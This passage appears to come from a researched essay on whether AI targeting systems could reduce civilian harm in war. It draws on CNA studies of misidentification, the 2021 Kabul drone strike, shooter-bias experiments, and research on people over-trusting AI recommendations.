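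Several proposals would produce better evidence. The Just Security article calls on Congress to require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms were involved whenever civilians are harmed, even if the algorithms only supported a decision. Foreign Policy in Focus proposes that, when there is credible evidence of grave harm, a system be suspended from similar missions until independent reviewers have examined the data and the approvals. Those reviewers would need the system's score or recommendation, the threshold at the time, the age of each record, and how long each person spent on the decision. For Minab, this information could show whether any AI system handled the school's entry, and whether the people who approved the strike could see how old the entry was.

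## Civilian harm caused by human error

A targeting system that chose the wrong person in one strike out of ten would save lives only if the officers it replaced made that mistake more often. Armies do not publish a comparable error rate for people. But there is good evidence of how people make these mistakes, which gives some idea of which ones a machine could prevent.

### How the mistakes happen

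Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, classified the causes of real incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They work at CNA, an American research organisation that advises the US military. They put the number of incidents at about 2,000 in one passage and at several thousand in another. They found two main causes:

- Misidentification: forces attack civilians whom they believe to be a military target. They may misread someone's appearance or behaviour, or they may attach correct information about a fighter to the wrong person, as when a drone crew loses a fighter's car and goes on following a similar one.
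- Collateral damage: the target is real, but civilians near it die. Commanders expected this in some cases, but more often nobody had noticed the civilians, or the weapon missed or set off another explosion.

In Afghanistan, about half of the incidents of civilian harm were misidentifications. Between 2006 and 2008, commanders assumed that civilians died because they were near real targets, and the number of incidents kept rising despite their precautions. After analysts studied the actual causes and commanders changed their guidance, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year, without the use of AI.

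Lewis and Ilachinski call people moving undetected into the target area a leading cause of civilian harm in recent American operations, but they do not give its overall share. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) studied 216 cases from Iraq and Syria in which the military accepted that it had probably harmed civilians. Failure to detect civilians was a factor in a fifth of them, and in 37 per cent of such cases at the sites that the New York Times visited.

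Some of the mistakes began with poor communication. Soldiers at checkpoints shone green lasers at approaching drivers to warn them to stop, but some drivers took green to mean "go", and the soldiers fired on them. Taking more time prevented other mistakes. One helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road, apparently to bury a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to shoot, so they moved to get a better view and saw that the two were children.

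Lewis and Ilachinski propose that armies start with four uses of AI, all of which warn people and none of which chooses a target. The software would raise an alert when:

- someone enters the area around a target;
- the scene has changed since the army estimated civilian casualties, for example because more cars are parked outside;
- the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one the crew began following;
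- a protected symbol is visible, such as a red cross, which operators can miss on infrared sensors.

Australia's armed forces have tested the last of these in the field. Lewis and Ilachinski report no error rates for any of them, so nobody can tell from their study how many deaths the alerts would prevent. The alerts also do little about misread behaviour, which was central to the best-documented recent case.

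### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a California-based aid group, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at the airport. According to a U.S. Central Command (2021) briefing, the military had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in 36 hours, and a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. As many as six drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. When Ahmadi's white Corolla stopped there, the strike team began to follow it.

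The table combines the military's account with *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), which draws on 66 pages of the military's investigation.

| What the team saw | What they inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am: the car stops at the compound and a man hands over a bag | This is the car in the reports, and the airport bomber had used a similar bag | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
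| The car makes many stops | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Afternoon: men carefully load the boot | Explosives | He was taking home containers of water |
| 4:51 pm: the car enters a walled courtyard and a man approaches it | A base for the attack, and an accomplice | He was at home with his family |
| 4:53 pm: the missile causes a large fireball | The car had contained explosives | A propane tank had probably caught fire |

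Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that the Corolla is Afghanistan's most common car and that Ahmadi's home had an unreliable water supply. An aid worker might well have done everything in the table, so these observations should hardly have changed the odds that Ahmadi was a bomber.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he thought the intelligence was probably sound but that the team had linked it to the wrong house and car. Someone did fire rockets at the airport from a white Toyota the next day, about 200 metres from the supposed compound. So the team seems to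 have made both kinds of misidentification, first attaching a real threat to the wrong man and then misreading his behaviour as evidence of that threat.

They may also have had time to wait. According to one witness in Khan's documents, new intelligence indicated that the attack would not come until the next day, but the team worried about losing the car.

Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said found a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss. He found no violation of the law of war, and said of the team's belief, "It was not unreasonable; it just turned out to be incorrect". The team's standard was "reasonable certainty", close to Melzer's. A machine that only matched that standard could still kill a family like Ahmadi's.

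Lewis and Ilachinski think AI might have helped in two ways. An alert about people in the courtyard, perhaps with an automatic pause, could have given the team time to look again. A record of civilian sites could have shown that Ahmadi had spent part of the day at an aid group's office. Checking an address against a list hardly needs AI, though. Lewis writes in Just Security's *Hidden Negligence* that the office should already have been in the systems the military uses to avoid hitting aid groups.

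To trigger the alert, a detector would have had to find what the military later called "a few partially obscured forms", and the pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children far more often than adults. The alert would also have been useful only if it reached someone who could stop the strike. Children had also been visible from a CIA drone, but the information did not reach the crew in time. Lewis found a similar problem in air strikes in Afghanistan from 2010 and 2011, when drones were ten times as likely as manned aircraft to harm civilians, largely because people failed to pass on essential details.

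Companies now sell software meant to help militaries avoid harming civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two programs that Palantir demonstrated in June 2025. One searches around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes, and the other displays possible civilians for an officer to confirm or reject. The customer chooses the search radius and most of the data, and the standard list of protected sites can be out of date. Palantir's engineers gave no error rates for the tools.

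### Why nobody knows the human error rate

Lewis and Ilachinski define the rate of civilian harm as the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by the total. CNA monitored this rate for commanders in Afghanistan, but outsiders cannot calculate it from public records. Khan's figures do not give a reliable rate either. Her 216 cases equal about 0.4 per cent of the 50,000 air strikes she mentions, but the 50,000 include strikes in Afghanistan and cover a longer period than her records, and she had obtained fewer than half of the military's assessments.

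The military also often did not know whom it had killed. After bombing the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in 2016, it reported 85 dead fighters and later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died. The New York Times visited the site and counted more than 120 dead villagers. Misidentification was involved in 4 per cent of the cases in the military's records, but it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents at the sites the newspaper visited. Those sites were not a random sample, so 17 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the overall rate. The military's figure is probably too low, because its assessors had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and someone who reviews the same video with the same assumptions is likely to repeat the original mistake.

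Even an accurate count of bad strikes would give only the share of attacks that went wrong. To compare people with a classifier, an army would also need to know how many civilians its officers had watched and correctly left alone, and how many fighters they had failed to identify.

The gaps in these records would also affect a machine trained on them. For 19 days after the Kabul strike, officials maintained that it had killed an Islamic State target. A classifier trained on the military's records during that time could have learned to treat Ahmadi's workday activities as signs of a bomber. Reporters corrected the error, but few strikes receive so much attention.

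### Experiments on deciding whether to shoot

Researchers can calculate error rates in laboratory experiments because they know who is armed and count every decision. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) showed people pictures of Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects, and had them press one button to shoot and another not to. White participants were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was white. When participants had less time to respond, the bias appeared in their mistakes. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, people with 630 milliseconds to respond are more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men, while with 850 milliseconds the bias tends to affect only their speed.

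Correll and colleagues also found that Black participants showed about as much bias as white ones, which suggests that the bias comes from stereotypes people know about rather than from personal hostility.

In later studies, racial bias in decisions to shoot is common but depends on the task and the people tested. Mekawi and Bresin (2015), in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?*, combined 42 studies and found small biases in speed and in readiness to shoot. *Pulling away from the trigger* describes an experiment in which race made no difference for unarmed men, but participants were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, tested 208 German police officers and 237 civilians with pictures of white and Arab men, and found similar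 shooter bias among police and civilians. They also cite studies of police that found no bias, and one in which officers favoured Black men.

These tasks are closer to a soldier's decision at a checkpoint than to the eight hours of surveillance in Kabul, and the right answer is always visible. The bias found in them matters for training data because an army's labellers may share it.

### Would a machine without anger do better?

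Arkin's case for his ethical governor relied partly on a US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. About a tenth admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property. Troops who reported a lot of anger were roughly twice as likely to admit such mistreatment.

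These findings are serious, and a machine would not kick anyone out of anger. But the survey measured attitudes and admitted abuse, so it does not show how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. It also does not record cases of restraint. In 2010, for example, an American pilot, Houston Cantwell, saw a convoy under fire in an Afghan town. He believed the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings the fire came from, but he and his wingman held back because civilians were nearby. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later.

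Arkin's argument is strongest for harm caused by anger, fear or revenge. It is weaker for a case like Kabul, where nothing in the published accounts suggests that the team wanted to hurt civilians. The team misread ordinary behaviour, and a machine without emotions could make the same mistake if it had learned from their judgements.

### People checking machines

Armies usually promise that a person will check a machine's recommendations. The 20-second reviews that officers described in Gaza left little time for this, but people also defer to machines when they aren't rushed.

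*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiments. Participants briefly saw aerial pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to decide which it was. A robot then gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. They had already chosen an answer before the robot gave its opinion, so requiring an officer to decide before seeing a machine's advice may not be enough to prevent such errors.

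Suppose ten of every 100 people a system flags are civilians, and a reviewer working alone would recognise seven of the ten. If he defers to the system in two-thirds of those seven cases, he will save only two or three civilians.

The participants were not soldiers, and trained officers might do better, but expertise protects only partially. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists X-ray images with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the advice was right, but only about 45 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists given wrong advice classified about 20 per cent correctly.

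Knowing a little about AI may make human error more likely. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most.

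Devitt (2022) argues that layers of software can push officers to comply with a machine's assessment, and that the public will then blame the officers for the result. Her claim is not an experimental finding, but the experiments make it plausible.

Over-reliance could also weaken the protective alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski propose. A false alert wastes some time and may let a real target escape. But a crew used to hearing an alert whenever a civilian appears may stop looking for civilians themselves, and assume a courtyard is empty when no alert sounds. Commanders may also use a safer tool to justify riskier attacks. Lewis told Khan that the military had done this with precise missiles, making strikes in city streets that it might not have attempted before.
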